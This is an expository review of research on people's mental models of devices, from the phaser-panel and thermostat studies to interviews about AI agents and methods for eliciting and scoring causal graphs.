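Each group had only five people, and because they could see the diagram, the experiment provides little evidence of what people can do from memory. But it does show how they used their knowledge to decide what to do, because they explained their reasons as they worked.

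### From the diagram to a button press

Suppose someone has to fire with the main accumulator and has never learned the steps. The person can find them by starting at the phaser bank and working backward through the diagram:

1. The phaser bank needs energy from the main accumulator, which discharges when someone presses the main button.
2. The main button works only if the selector is set to main, so that has to happen first.
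3. The main accumulator gets its energy from the booster, and the booster gets it from the ship through the power switch, so the switch has to be on.

The plan is therefore to turn on the power, set the selector to main and press the main button. Suppose that, with the power on, the booster's light comes on but the main accumulator's light stays dark. The booster is sending out energy, so the main accumulator must have failed. The diagram shows one other path to the phaser bank, through the secondary accumulator, so the person sets the selector to secondary and presses the secondary button, without having to know what an accumulator is.

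*A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) describes a computer program that carries out this kind of reasoning. The program stored the diagram as a list of connections and had 59 rules for tracing energy, finding a path and operating the controls. Given the diagram of a rather different device, the program could operate it with the same rules.

He then tested whether people paused where the program had more to work out. He counted the operations the program performed before each action and compared the count with how long people took. Together with other factors, such as each person's usual speed, the count explained 30% of the variation in 439 response times. The figure rose to 43% when he kept only the 41 of 94 sequences in which people's pauses already followed a pattern similar to the program's, but that selection favours the program.

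Most of the sequences that didn't fit had no long pauses, and they became more common towards the end of the session. Kieras concluded that these people had stopped working things out and were following procedures they had learned along the way. The program is therefore a plausible account of how some people use a mental model at first, but not of everything they do with the panel.

### What the model has to contain

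The response times came from a third experiment, which Kieras and Bovair also reported briefly in the 1984 journal version of their paper. The original training had mixed a story, some engineering background and a description of how the controls related to the parts, and any of these might have helped. Kieras separated the story from the information about the controls. Ten people learned the *Star Trek* story and what each control did to the flow of energy. Another ten learned the same thing about a "buffer", two "activators" and a "pulser", without the story. Five read about the physics of phasers, including dilithium crystals and energon rings, but learned nothing about the controls. Five more got neither the story nor the information about the controls.

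All 30 people then had to work out how to operate the panel in the ten situations. They averaged this many actions per situation:

| | Without information about the controls | With information about the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Without the story | 24.3 | 6.3 |
| With the story | 17.7 | 6.3 |

Information about the controls made a large difference. The effect of the story was not statistically significant, but with only five people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The people who read about phaser physics had a text of similar length, a diagram and a quiz, yet they needed nearly three times as many actions as the people who knew what the controls did. This answers the objection that the model group in the first two experiments did better only because they had studied longer.

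Kieras and Bovair had already concluded that knowing how a device works helps only if the user can infer the operating steps from it. Such knowledge can be very superficial. Even a physically absurd model of the phaser bank is good enough if its connections are right. Explaining energon rings doesn't help the user choose a button. In the terms used earlier, people needed the causal structure that links the controls to the goal, but not a complete model.

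Misunderstanding how a device's parts connect can cause trouble even when the rest of a person's mental model is right. A couple of people in the second experiment seemed to think that the selector sat between the booster and the accumulators, so that setting it to main turned on the main accumulator. Kieras and Bovair suspect that a similar confusion made some procedures hard for the model group in the first experiment.

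The same principle may explain why teaching a model had only weak and inconsistent effects in a similar experiment by Polson and colleagues in 1983, which Kieras describes. When the researchers re-examined the model, they found that people could infer only some of the procedures from it. This explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. Kieras suggested that next time they build a simulation first and use it to find out what people needed to know.

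In their review, *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, Carroll and Olson report that Kieras and Bovair found no benefit from teaching a model. Kieras and Bovair's figures contradict this, and Carroll and Olson may have confused this study with the experiment by Polson and colleagues.

### Operating without a model

There is a good argument that people don't need a mental model to operate most devices. Kieras and Bovair give the example of the telephone. Very few people know how the extremely complex network behind it works, yet almost anyone can dial an overseas call with a little instruction. Some large makers of word processors had also decided not to explain in their manuals how the products worked, and many people learned from those manuals in a reasonable time. But Kieras and Bovair add that many of these learners' errors seemed to come from not having that information.

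Their explanation is that the telephone has few procedures and the task makes most of them obvious, so there is little to infer. Practice can also leave little to infer about a more complicated device. An expert who already has a procedure for nearly every situation may seldom think about how the device works. Because experts usually know both how a system works and how to operate it, the first kind of knowledge can seem to support the second even if they rarely use it.

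If this is right, a model should help people most when they face an unfamiliar task, deal with a fault, look for a more efficient method or try to recall a half-forgotten procedure. A calculator study by Halasz and Moran from the early 1980s fits this prediction. They taught some students step-by-step sequences for standard calculations and taught others how the calculator's internal registers worked. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* reports that the two groups performed identically on standard problems, but that the students who had learned about the registers did better on new ones.

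A mental model doesn't make every new task easy, however. Schlager and Ogden taught students to write database queries by giving them either a set of methods or a mental model. Both sped up learning for the types of query they covered, and students had trouble only with queries that differed from what they had learned. A model of one part of a system may help no more than a set of methods when the task involves another part.

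The form of the instructions also matters, and the best form can depend on the task. On the phaser panel, the table of faults is convenient for looking up what to do, while the diagram makes it easier to work out why a light is off. In *Instruction and Practice in Learning to Use a Device* (1996), Bibby and Payne found a similar pattern with a simple device. One type of instruction led to better performance on one type of task, and another type of instruction led to better performance on a different task. A researcher who tested only one of the tasks would have wrongly concluded that one type of instruction was better overall.

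The crossover disappeared with practice, so a test given late in training might have missed it. But the original instructions may still have mattered. Bibby and Payne recorded people thinking aloud and built computer models of their strategies. The usual theory is that practice gradually turns instructions into automatic rules for action, but this accounted for only one of the two groups. Bibby and Payne could reproduce the other group's changes of strategy only by assuming that people were still consulting a model of the device's layout. Two practised users can therefore perform equally well but differ in how they later improve.

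Staderman (2003), in *Communicating expertise in system operation and fault diagnosis to non-experts*, studied the effect of displaying a model to people while they work. Following Kieras and Bovair's approach, Staderman compared five computer displays of a simple control panel. One showed only the panel. The others added a diagram of its functions, put directions on the panel, or let people interact with the diagram, with or without directions. Staderman expected the panel with directions to give the best results, but the people who saw only the panel were the fastest and made the fewest errors.

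This is compatible with the earlier results, because Kieras and Bovair made people study the diagram and pass a quiz before they operated the device. Someone who first sees a diagram during a task has more to read. If the panel is simple enough to work out by trying it, reading the diagram may take more time than it saves.

### What a teaching experiment can show

The strength of these experiments is that the researchers decide who learns how the device works. Kieras and Bovair randomly assigned people to groups and taught one group the model, so the differences that followed are good evidence that knowledge can cause better performance. A survey showing that the best experienced operators understood the device would be weaker evidence, because their understanding might have come from long practice, or an interest in machines might have led to both their understanding and their skill. Later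 researchers have taught people about more complicated systems in a similar way, including how a music recommender chooses songs.

But the design provides much less evidence about the models people form on their own. The model group believed that energy flowed from a booster to two accumulators because the experimenters had just told them so. The benefit of teaching them this doesn't show that ordinary users would arrive at the same idea, or think in diagrams at all. In *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, Carroll and Olson object more broadly that much of the evidence that people have mental models came from teaching experiments or from people's own reports, which might be rationalisations after the fact.

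The rote group also formed beliefs about the panel, which complicates the comparison. When Kieras and Bovair asked people to describe the panel afterwards, most of the rote group recognised the power switch, and some said that the selector chose between different paths or circuits. Others thought the panel was a security board, or something from a factory. Kieras and Bovair reported only typical answers, without counts, because they had not collected the descriptions under controlled conditions. The experiment therefore compared people who had been given a good model with people who had made up their own as best they could, and only the first group took a quiz on what they knew.

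## Interviews, thinking aloud and teaching back

To study the models people form on their own, researchers need *elicitation*, any procedure that puts a person's mental model into a form others can examine. The most direct method is to have the person talk. Sanchez and colleagues distinguish interviews, which the researcher leads, from thinking aloud and teach-back, in which the participant decides most of what to mention.

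### How each procedure runs

An interviewer prepares topics in advance and follows up on the answers. People who don't think of themselves as technical may say little when asked "How does it work?", so it helps to break the question up. In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) asked office workers about a door display that estimated whether it was a good time to interrupt their manager. They asked what the system could sense, which of these inputs mattered most and how the system turned them into an estimate. They then had each person check their answers against occasions when they had noticed or used the display.

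Fixed topics make the answers easy to compare, but the questions can also teach people about the system. Someone who had never thought about sensors learns from a question about them that the system probably has some.

In a think-aloud session, a person uses the system and says whatever comes to mind, while the researcher records it and interrupts as little as possible. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) includes a typical script. Participants answer three questions with ChatGPT and try to voice every thought as they work. If they don't, the interviewer asks what they think the correct answer is, how confident they are on a scale of 1 to 7, and what would make them more confident. This method lets the researcher hear a belief at the moment it affects what someone does. But people whose task is going well may say nothing about how the system works, and beliefs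 that the task doesn't call for won't come up.

In teach-back, the user explains the system to someone else. The researcher can play a newcomer who asks what the system is and how to do something with it, but who never corrects the user or supplies a technical term. Because the user chooses what to include, what they leave out is informative. A cook who teaches the gas grill without mentioning the igniter may not know about it or may think it too obvious to mention, so the newcomer should ask how the flame gets started.

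A lesson can easily turn into a list of steps. Tullio and colleagues cite a study by Borgman in which people found it easier to describe how to do tasks on an information retrieval system than to describe the system itself. Carroll and Olson would call such steps a method rather than a mental model. The newcomer therefore has to keep asking why each step is necessary and what would happen without it.

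### From a transcript to a score

The researcher first splits the transcript into units, usually single claims about the system, since one sentence can contain several. A coding scheme then defines the categories and gives rules for assigning units to them. Tullio and colleagues, for example, had codes for the sensors people believed the system had, if-then conditions, connections that feed one part's output into another, and patterns the system had learned over time.

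Take an ordinary home thermostat, and let the reference model contain four facts. The thermostat senses the room's temperature, it turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting, it turns the furnace off when the room reaches the setting, and the furnace burns at one constant rate. Here is an invented answer to the question of how it works:

| What the person said | Code | Correct? |
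|---|---|---|
| "It can tell how warm the room is." | input: room temperature | yes |
| "When the room gets too cold, it starts the furnace." | condition: cold room, furnace on | yes |
| "The higher I set it, the hotter the furnace burns." | connection: setting to rate of burning | no |
| "I think it checks the weather outside as well." | input: outdoor temperature | no |
| "I put it on 75 when I get home." | habit | not scored |

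Two of the four beliefs are correct, so soundness is 50%. They cover two of the four facts, so completeness is 50% too.

Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, list three faults that a comparison like this should detect: missing, irrelevant and wrongly related elements. The answer has all three. It leaves out the furnace switching off, and it includes the weather, which this thermostat has no information about. It also misdescribes how the setting affects the furnace, since the setting determines when the furnace stops, not how hot it burns. Schrills and Franke want researchers to record the kind of fault because a count of wrong predictions doesn't show what caused them.

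The scores also depend on the coding rules. If the rules exclude guesses, the line about the weather isn't counted and soundness rises to 67%, though the person's beliefs haven't changed. The last line is also hard to code. If this person is comfortable at 68, setting the thermostat to 75 suggests they expect it to heat the house faster, but a coder can't tell unless the interviewer asked.

To check that the scores don't depend on one person's reading, a second coder works through some of the transcripts independently. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of units they code alike, but this can look high by luck. Suppose each of two coders marks 80 of 100 statements as correct, and they agree on 84 of the 100. If they had handed out their marks at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 68%, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a common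 correction, measures how far they got from chance towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

Two coders who agree perfectly may still share a misreading, so kappa measures the consistency of the coding and not its truth.

Many interview studies sort people into types instead of scoring them. In *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues derived four mental models from 21 interviews. A type shows how a person's beliefs fit together, which a count of correct statements doesn't, but it doesn't measure how wrong the person is.

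### Two theories of the thermostat

Many people believe that a furnace burns hotter when they turn up the thermostat. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, called this the *valve theory* because people who hold it think the thermostat works like a tap, letting through more heat the further it is opened. In the alternative, the *feedback theory*, the thermostat switches the furnace on and off to keep the room near the chosen temperature. Heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially right.

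Kempton interviewed 30 Michigan households about energy in general, then held eight interviews with 12 people that focused on comfort and thermostats. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, was the clearest valve theorist. He called himself ignorant about thermostats and said he couldn't give a technical description. But when Kempton asked him to explain the thermostat in terms of how he used it, he immediately compared it to a car's gas pedal.

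His other answers fitted the comparison. He said that in a cold house he might turn the thermostat up high to get a lot of warm air quickly and then turn it down. He named electric mixers and water faucets as similar devices and rejected light switches, which are only on or off. He thought a house stays at a steady temperature because the person at the dial balances the heat coming in against the heat escaping. Kempton could therefore infer the theory from an explanation, a set of analogies and a reported habit, which together are much better evidence than one remark about the dial.

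The feedback theorists often described the thermostat as if it were a person. A farmer said of the furnace that "she'll kick off automatically" at the right temperature, and others spoke of the thermostat feeling too cold. Kempton summarized their metaphor as a little person who works the furnace switch according to how warm the room feels. These people had the mechanism roughly right, so describing a device in human terms does not by itself show that someone's model is wrong.

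To study behaviour, Kempton used hourly thermostat records collected over two years in 26 New Jersey townhouses. In one house, the setting changed mainly at times when people would be getting up, going out, coming home or going to bed, which fits the feedback theory. In another, somebody changed it at least once an hour whenever anyone seemed to be awake, with settings from 61 to 85°F. People might do this if they thought they had to balance the heat themselves.

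Kempton did not interview these households, and he acknowledges that a family quarrelling over the temperature could produce the same record. The evidence linking theory to behaviour is therefore mostly what the Michigan informants said they did. People's behaviour can also hide what they believe. Bill sometimes chose his final setting and waited in the cold, as a feedback theorist would, because he had a "Calvinist" sense that turning the heat up high was sinful.

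Later records have the same ambiguity. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* used 12 months of radiator settings from 47 flats and found that about a quarter of the households hardly touched the controls. The settings don't show whether these households trusted the controls to hold a temperature or had no idea what the controls did.

Two of the 12 people in the focused interviews gave the full valve theory and at least three more gave part of it. From this and two surveys by other researchers, Kempton estimated that 25 to 50% of Americans used at least part of the theory. It survives partly because it gives good advice. Kempton describes three cases:

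- When it gets colder outside, the valve theory says to turn up the heat. The feedback theory says there is no need, but in many houses the draughtier rooms do get colder.
- When someone comes in from the cold, their clothes and the walls are still cold after the air has reached its normal temperature. Setting the thermostat high for a while makes them comfortable sooner, even though the furnace burns no hotter.
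- A higher setting uses more fuel. The valve theory predicts this for the wrong reason, since the extra fuel replaces heat that a warmer house loses through its walls and roof.

The third case matters most for the heating bill. One woman's husband reasoned from the feedback theory that turning the heat down at night saves nothing, because the furnace has to warm the whole house up again in the morning. He was wrong, but he would have needed a theory of heat loss to see why. People who hold the valve theory correctly conclude that turning the heat down does save fuel, even if they have no theory of heat loss.

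The valve theory also has drawbacks. People who hold it may keep adjusting a thermostat that would regulate the temperature without their help, and they waste energy if they forget to turn it down. Kempton supported the point about comfort with a thought experiment, not measurements. But the argument is sound within its scope, and it shows a limit of scoring beliefs against an engineer's reference model, because a low score for soundness doesn't measure how well the belief works at home.

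### Six weeks with a display on the door

Thermostats change little from year to year, so Kempton's informants had long since settled on their theories. Tullio and colleagues watched people form theories about a new system. For three months, software first asked four managers in a university's human resources department, once an hour, how interruptible they were. From their answers, it learned a statistical model for each manager that estimated interruptibility from signs such as typing, mouse movements, open windows on the computer and the sound of talking. A display outside each office then showed the current estimate as a colour between red and green.

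The participants were eight of the managers' staff, none of whom knew anything about programming or machine learning. Over six weeks, each had one interview before the screens went up and four more roughly a week apart. One group's screens showed only the colour, while the other group's also listed up to three of the signs that had most influenced the estimate, such as keyboard activity.

People's beliefs about the inputs became more accurate over the weeks, but no more complete. They named fewer sensors, while the number of correct ones stayed at about two. They ruled sensors out by watching the display and considering what seemed feasible, which sometimes misled them. One person correctly ruled out cameras, but only because cameras would be "too Big Brother". Another had a conversation in her manager's office, saw no change in the display and wrongly concluded that the system didn't use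 sound.

Beliefs about how the system reached its estimate hardly changed. Two people thought it followed a chain of yes-or-no rules. Another two thought it recognised the manager's current activity and looked up how important that was. Three thought it compared current activity with a past average, which was closest to the truth.

The eighth person believed throughout that the manager set the colour by hand. When asked why the screen might show red while the manager was free, the person suggested that the manager had finished something and not yet pressed the key. The list of signs on the screen did not change this belief, because the person took it for the manager's justification of the colour. The other seven had explained the display by a mechanism rather than by somebody's decision. With either kind of explanation, people could accommodate awkward evidence, usually by adding a special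 case.

Seeing the list of signs made no clear difference to anyone's model, and people who learned of a new sensor from the screen had usually forgotten it by the next week. But each group had only about four people, so this is weak evidence that such a list is useless. Tullio and colleagues also take the stability of the models as a sign that their interviews were reliable, because people had to describe the whole system afresh each time. That is fair, but people can remember last week's answer and stick to it. Several said at the end that they had little confidence in their own accounts.

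### Mechanisms and intentions

People interviewed about current AI systems give both kinds of explanation. Which kind they give seems to depend on what they use the system for.

People who use an AI agent to find information tend to think of it as a search engine. In *Building Appropriate Mental Models*, Brachman, Kunde and colleagues (2025) gave 24 people four information-seeking tasks with Gent, an AI agent that splits a problem into actions, gives a reason for each and cites its sources. Participants' mental models centred on search and often left out the language model and the software that directs its actions. A summary of the study, *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), reports that 17 of the 24 talked about search and only nine mentioned ideas such as large language models. Participants judged accuracy partly by the websites Gent cited, but also by the length and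 style of its answers, and they were often confident in wrong answers.

The search-engine model is a metaphor in Carroll and Olson's sense, and it is partly true, since Gent does look things up. It is misleading because a search engine passes on what a page says, whereas a language model composes a new answer that may differ from the page. Someone who checks only that the source is respectable will miss that kind of error.

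Other users describe the same step in human terms. In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, interviewees often assumed that chatbots had "read" and "understood" the sources they linked to. Some used these words only as shorthand, as Kempton's farmer did, but for others the comparison with a person seemed to add to their misconceptions. Someone coding the transcript can't tell from the verb alone which use is meant, so the interviewer has to ask a further question, such as whether the chatbot would notice if the linked page contradicted its answer.

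One person may also hold several accounts of a system at once. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports interviews about labels that show how confident a chatbot is in its answer. One participant thought high confidence meant that the system had double-checked its work, and another that the answer matched its source exactly. Several moved between conflicting interpretations during one interview. A coding scheme that assigns each person one model would not record these shifts.

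Thinking aloud can reveal how such beliefs affect what people do. Hoefer's *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development* describes 18 people who tried out a calendar that turns a spoken account of the day into entries. The system could generally handle a rambling story, but some people dictated one short entry at a time. One of them, who had used Zoom's transcription feature, explained that they had to "speak like a computer". Another participant thought of the AI as a friendly little guy in the computer. The computer science students were the most cautious, while people with less experience of technology spoke more as they would to a friend. Here the human-like model led people to use the system better, much as the valve theory sometimes does.

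Intentions become prominent when people hand over a long piece of work. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals who were very experienced with AI tools to imagine a project lasting several months. Each spent 20 minutes writing instructions for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing them for an AI, in varying order, and then explained the differences in an interview. The instructions averaged 346 words for the AI and 175 for the colleague.

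Participants expected a human colleague to work out what they really wanted, but expected an AI to take the request literally. One worried that an AI told to use a database would pick a powerful one that was very hard to maintain, while a colleague would see that the project needed something simple. Participants also thought an AI would keep going when it should stop and ask. One therefore required the AI to report daily on what it had learned, what it would do next and whether its thinking had changed. For the human colleague, he wrote about the team's vision, because he considered motivation most important.

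Some participants still mentioned mechanism. They attributed the AI's tendency to press on to its training to follow instructions, and they talked about its capacity for reading huge amounts of material. But they mostly wanted to know whether it would grasp their purpose, which they could not have learned from a list of its parts.

Petridis and colleagues never had an AI carry out the instructions, so they can report what people expected but not whether those expectations were correct. To test them, a researcher would have to give agents deliberately vague instructions and count how often the agents chose badly or failed to ask for clarification. The results would also go out of date quickly, because participants had Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 in mind, and Petridis and colleagues expect people to need step-by-step instructions less as systems get better at inferring intent.

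### Whether people make up their answers

These methods all rely on people's own reports, which may be unreliable. In a well-known review, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) presented evidence that people have little or no direct access to their own higher mental processes. People may fail to notice what influenced them, or notice it without realising that it had any effect. When asked for their reasons, they work out what would plausibly cause such a response and sincerely report that as the cause.

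Psychologists have disagreed about how well people can report their own mental processes. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's review was selective and that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters expected. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson, who thought the evidence was enough to dismiss any argument based on introspection, with Ericsson and Simon, who in 1984 defended verbal reports as a rich source of data to combine with others.

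Research on mental models can avoid much of this dispute. If Kempton asks Bill what the furnace does at a higher setting, Bill only has to say what he believes about the furnace, without observing his own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson hold that people explain themselves by consulting their theories of what causes what, and the interviewer is trying to learn just such a theory.

The reply doesn't cover every interview question, though. To answer "Why did you turn it up just now?", Bill has to report on a mental process, and he might cite the valve theory when he had acted out of habit. Coders should therefore separate what people say about the device from what they say about their own reasons. Thinking aloud helps a little, because people voice their thoughts as they have them instead of reconstructing them later.

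People can also make up a theory of the device during an interview. Bill remembered that his parents' furnace used to turn itself on and off at night, which the valve theory couldn't explain. He suggested to Kempton that some sophisticated thermostats might measure the temperature. Seven months later, he told Kempton that the questioning had "forced" this theory on him and that he had soon forgotten it. A coder with only the first transcript would have credited him with part of the feedback theory.

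Earlier questions can have the same effect on a whole group. In a survey that Kempton cites, Gentner and Tenney asked 43 students how they would heat a cold house as quickly as possible. The share who would set the thermostat above the temperature they wanted ranged from 24% to 46%, depending on what the researchers had asked beforehand about similar situations. Some of these students presumably had no settled theory of how thermostats work and borrowed one from what they had just been thinking about.

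Researchers can find out which beliefs last by going back to people later, as Kempton did with Bill, or by looking at what people do before anyone asks for an explanation. The professionals in Petridis and colleagues' study wrote their demands for daily reports before the interview began, so they can't have invented that worry to satisfy an interviewer. But the researchers had asked each of them to write one version for a person and another for an AI, which hints that the two should differ. Having one group write for a person and a separate group write for an AI would remove the hint.

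## Drawing causal graphs and imagining parts removed

Interviewers have to code people's answers before scoring them, and two people may describe the same belief in very different words. A causal graph needs less interpretation because a researcher can compare each arrow with a reference graph. Tatlidil and colleagues, who asked people to imagine a desk lamp without its outlet, compared two ways of eliciting these graphs.

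### From answers to arrows

Everyone in the study saw a labelled diagram of an object and a table giving the job of each part. One group learned that an arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y, then drew arrows between the parts in Loopy, an online drawing tool. The other group considered the parts in pairs and said whether the second part would still do its job if someone removed the first. The researchers counted a "no" as an arrow from the first part to the second.

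Both groups also had to consider the job of the whole object, which could be an effect but never a cause. For example, a desk lamp can't provide "elevated soft light" without its base, so the base gets an arrow to the lamp's job, even though it doesn't help the bulb or the cord work.

Suppose the object is a hand-cranked desk fan. The crank turns the gears, the gears turn the shaft, the shaft turns the blades, and a stand holds the fan up so that the air reaches the user's face. Five parts make 25 questions, 20 about one part's effect on another and five about a part's effect on the whole fan's job. The instructions tell people to answer "no" even when the effect is indirect. Someone who understands the fan perfectly therefore answers "no" to four questions about removing the crank, because the gears, the shaft, the blades and the fan as a whole would all stop doing their jobs. This person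 answers "no" to 11 of the 25 questions.

The researchers then delete every arrow that skips a step. If the crank affects the gears and the gears affect the shaft, the arrow from the crank to the shaft goes. Five arrows remain:

crank → gears → shaft → blades → air at face height
stand → air at face height

This rule works only if no part affects another both directly and indirectly, which Tatlidil and colleagues say is true of their objects. They also make an exception for parts that seem to depend on each other. One person thought the wick and the burner of a kerosene lamp depended on each other. Either could therefore have been the direct cause of what the chimney does, so the researchers kept both arrows.

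A single mistaken belief can also cause two errors. Someone who thinks the crank can't turn without the stand adds a false arrow from the stand to the crank. That creates an indirect path from the stand to the air, so the rule deletes the true arrow between them.

### Hits, false alarms and bias

To score a graph, Tatlidil and colleagues calculate two proportions:

hit rate = true links in the person's graph ÷ all links in the reference graph

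false alarm rate = false links in the person's graph ÷ all possible links missing from the reference graph

The hit rate is completeness under another name. It isn't enough by itself, because someone who answers "no" to everything would get a perfect hit rate before the deletions. The researchers therefore borrow two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well people can detect something, such as a faint flash of light, from how ready they are to say they saw it:

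d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] ÷ 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 80% into 0.84 and 10% into −1.28.

Suppose a woman draws the fan and gets the four arrows from the crank to the air right. But she thinks the mechanism can't turn without the stand, so she draws arrows from the stand to the crank and to the shaft, but omits the one from the stand to the air. She has drawn 4 of the 5 true links, so her hit rate is 0.8, and 2 of the 20 possible false links, so her false alarm rate is 0.1. Her d' is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1, and her c is −(0.84 − 1.28) ÷ 2, or about 0.2.

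A d' of 0 would mean that she included false links as readily as true ones, so 2.1 is a good score. Her c is slightly positive, which means she had a slight tendency to leave links out. A negative c would mean she tended to put them in.

A low false alarm rate can be misleading, however. A third of this woman's arrows are false, so her soundness is only 67%. Her false alarm rate is low because there are so many false arrows she could have drawn for the fan.

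Scoring each link separately also leaves out how the links fit together. Someone who thinks that air pressure moves a barometer's needle and that the needle causes storms has only one arrow out of place, but would expect pushing the needle to cause a storm. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) argues that researchers therefore often need a more demanding test that compares the links among three items at a time.

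### Lamps, then bicycles and toilets

The first experiment used four lamps with four to six parts each. Tatlidil and colleagues recruited 226 people online and excluded 31 from the drawing group because their graphs had no links or used the lamp's job as a cause. The second experiment used ten objects with five to 12 parts, including a bicycle, a toilet and a pistol. After similar exclusions, 233 people remained, and each worked on three objects. The table gives the averages.

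| | Lamps: drawing | Lamps: removal | Ten objects: drawing | Ten objects: removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links per graph | 4.69 | 6.96 | 8.40 | 21.82 |
| Hit rate | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| False alarm rate | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| d' | 1.46 | 2.14 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.08 | 1.06 | 0.35 |

The removal questions produced more true links and more false ones than drawing did. They also gave a clearly and significantly higher d' for all four lamps. Tatlidil and colleagues suspect that having to consider every pair makes people notice links they would otherwise overlook. The exclusions don't explain the result, since dropping the worst drawings should have helped the drawing group.

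The evidence from the second experiment is weaker. The overall difference in d' was significant, but for individual objects it was significant only for the paddle boat, the scooter and the tricycle. People who drew the scooter or the tricycle did no better than chance. For the sink and the two kitchen mixers, d' was higher with drawing, but not significantly.

The size of the advantage also depends on how d' is calculated. Tatlidil and colleagues calculated d' for each person and then averaged the results. Since z is infinite at 0 and 1, they replaced those rates with 0.01 and 0.99. For the second experiment, calculating d' from the average rates in the table instead gives nearly equal values, 0.79 for drawing and 0.84 for removal.

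Two features of the procedure may have favoured the removal questions. In the first experiment, only the removal group had to promise to give thoughtful answers. The researchers dropped the promise in the second experiment and the advantage was smaller, but they had also changed the objects. Tatlidil and colleagues also describe deleting indirect links only for the removal group. Under that rule, if a participant correctly believes that the crank indirectly affects the blades, the link is deleted when it comes from an answer to a removal question but counted as a false alarm when the participant draws it.

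Some answers scored as errors may be reasonable. The chimney of a kerosene lamp prevents smoke, and in the reference graph, fuel and fire are necessary for this because without them there is no smoke to prevent. A person who says the chimney would still work without them may be thinking of what chimneys can do, which is a reasonable way to answer. The kerosene lamp had the lowest scores of the four lamps, with hit rates of 0.29 for drawing and 0.61 for removal.

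### The price of asking about every pair

The number of removal questions grows with the square of the number of parts. The fan needs 25 questions, and an object with 12 parts needs 144. Grouping the questions by removed part helps, because people imagine each removal only once, but the list still gets long.

Kim (2025), *Structural vs. Functional Causal Models for Robotic Planning*, tried to reduce participants' work by having them sort the parts into groups and then answer questions about the groups and the parts. The hit rates were 0.33 for a bicycle, 0.38 for a sink and 0.38 for a toilet, compared with 0.56, 0.68 and 0.50 for the ordinary removal questions. For the sink, even freehand drawing had a higher hit rate, at 0.57.

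Neither drawing nor removal records how strong a link is, but researchers can ask about that too. In *Highways to happiness for autistic adults*, a study of what clinicians think affects well-being, clinicians rated causal links from 0 to 10, and their ratings were averaged into a network of arrows. However, the clinicians tended to give very high ratings to any link they thought was present, so the ratings may add less information than they seem to.

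The researchers also choose the parts. Tatlidil and colleagues left the socket out of the desk lamp because most desk lamps come with one installed, so people could not show what they knew about sockets. A list of parts can also remind people of things they would not have mentioned. In *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)*, people included an average of 8.87 influences on the Nile perch, a fish, in maps they made on a tablet, but mentioned only 3.70 in interviews. Some said the mapping had made them aware of how many influences there were.

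### Using the method on automated systems

People can see the parts of a lamp or a tricycle and imagine taking them away. For an automated system, the researchers would first have to decide what counts as a part. The parts of the coding agent that Sanchez and colleagues describe might include the project's files, the .gitignore list, the permission settings and the language model.

They would also have to reword the question, because it detects only parts that help other parts work. Suppose a user believes that the .gitignore list stops the agent from reading certain files. Asked whether the agent could still read those files with the list removed, the user will say yes. Under the scoring rule, that answer would count as seeing no link, even though the user believes there is a strong one. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking whether removing the list would change what the agent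 can read.

Backups cause a similar failure. On the phaser panel in Kieras and Bovair's experiments, either of two accumulators could supply the energy to fire. A user who understood the panel would say that the phasers could still fire with one accumulator removed, so neither accumulator would get its arrow in the graph. The researchers would have to ask about removing one when the other is already gone. An autopilot's mode can't be removed, because the autopilot is always in one mode or another, so researchers have to ask what would differ in another mode.

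The rule for deleting indirect links would cause more problems with automated systems than it did with lamps. If an AI agent searches the web before it answers, the user's question affects the answer both directly and through the pages the agent finds, but the rule would delete the direct arrow. Many automated systems also contain loops, such as the one between a thermostat and its furnace.

Finally, the researchers need a reference graph, which they may have to estimate from data if the system learned its behaviour. In *CausalXRL* (2026), people learned the basics of causality, watched a program play a simple strategy game, wrote down the causal dependencies they noticed, and then compared them with a causal graph that software had learned from the same gameplay. An estimated graph can be wrong, so a mismatch would not always be the person's mistake.

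### Giving people's graphs to a robot

The researchers who ran the lamp experiments wanted the graphs partly to help robots assemble and repair objects, so they could also evaluate a graph by measuring how much it helps a planner.

*Augmenting large language models with psychologically grounded models of causal reasoning* (Basu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how a simulated robot uses a causal graph to plan. At first the robot doesn't know which parts connect. It tries to join two parts at a time and loses a point for each try, but finishing earns as many points as there are possible pairs. Its score is therefore roughly the number of tries it avoids. The graph sets the robot's starting probabilities, with 0.9 for each connection in the graph and 0.1 for each of the others, so the robot tries the likely pairs first. Troubleshooting works similarly, except that the robot is looking for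 the cause of a fault, such as a back wheel that won't spin.

Even flawed graphs were useful. Basu, Tatlidil and colleagues (2025) supplied a planner with graphs from people recruited online. In simulation, these graphs doubled the average reward for assembly and multiplied it by 1.4 for troubleshooting.

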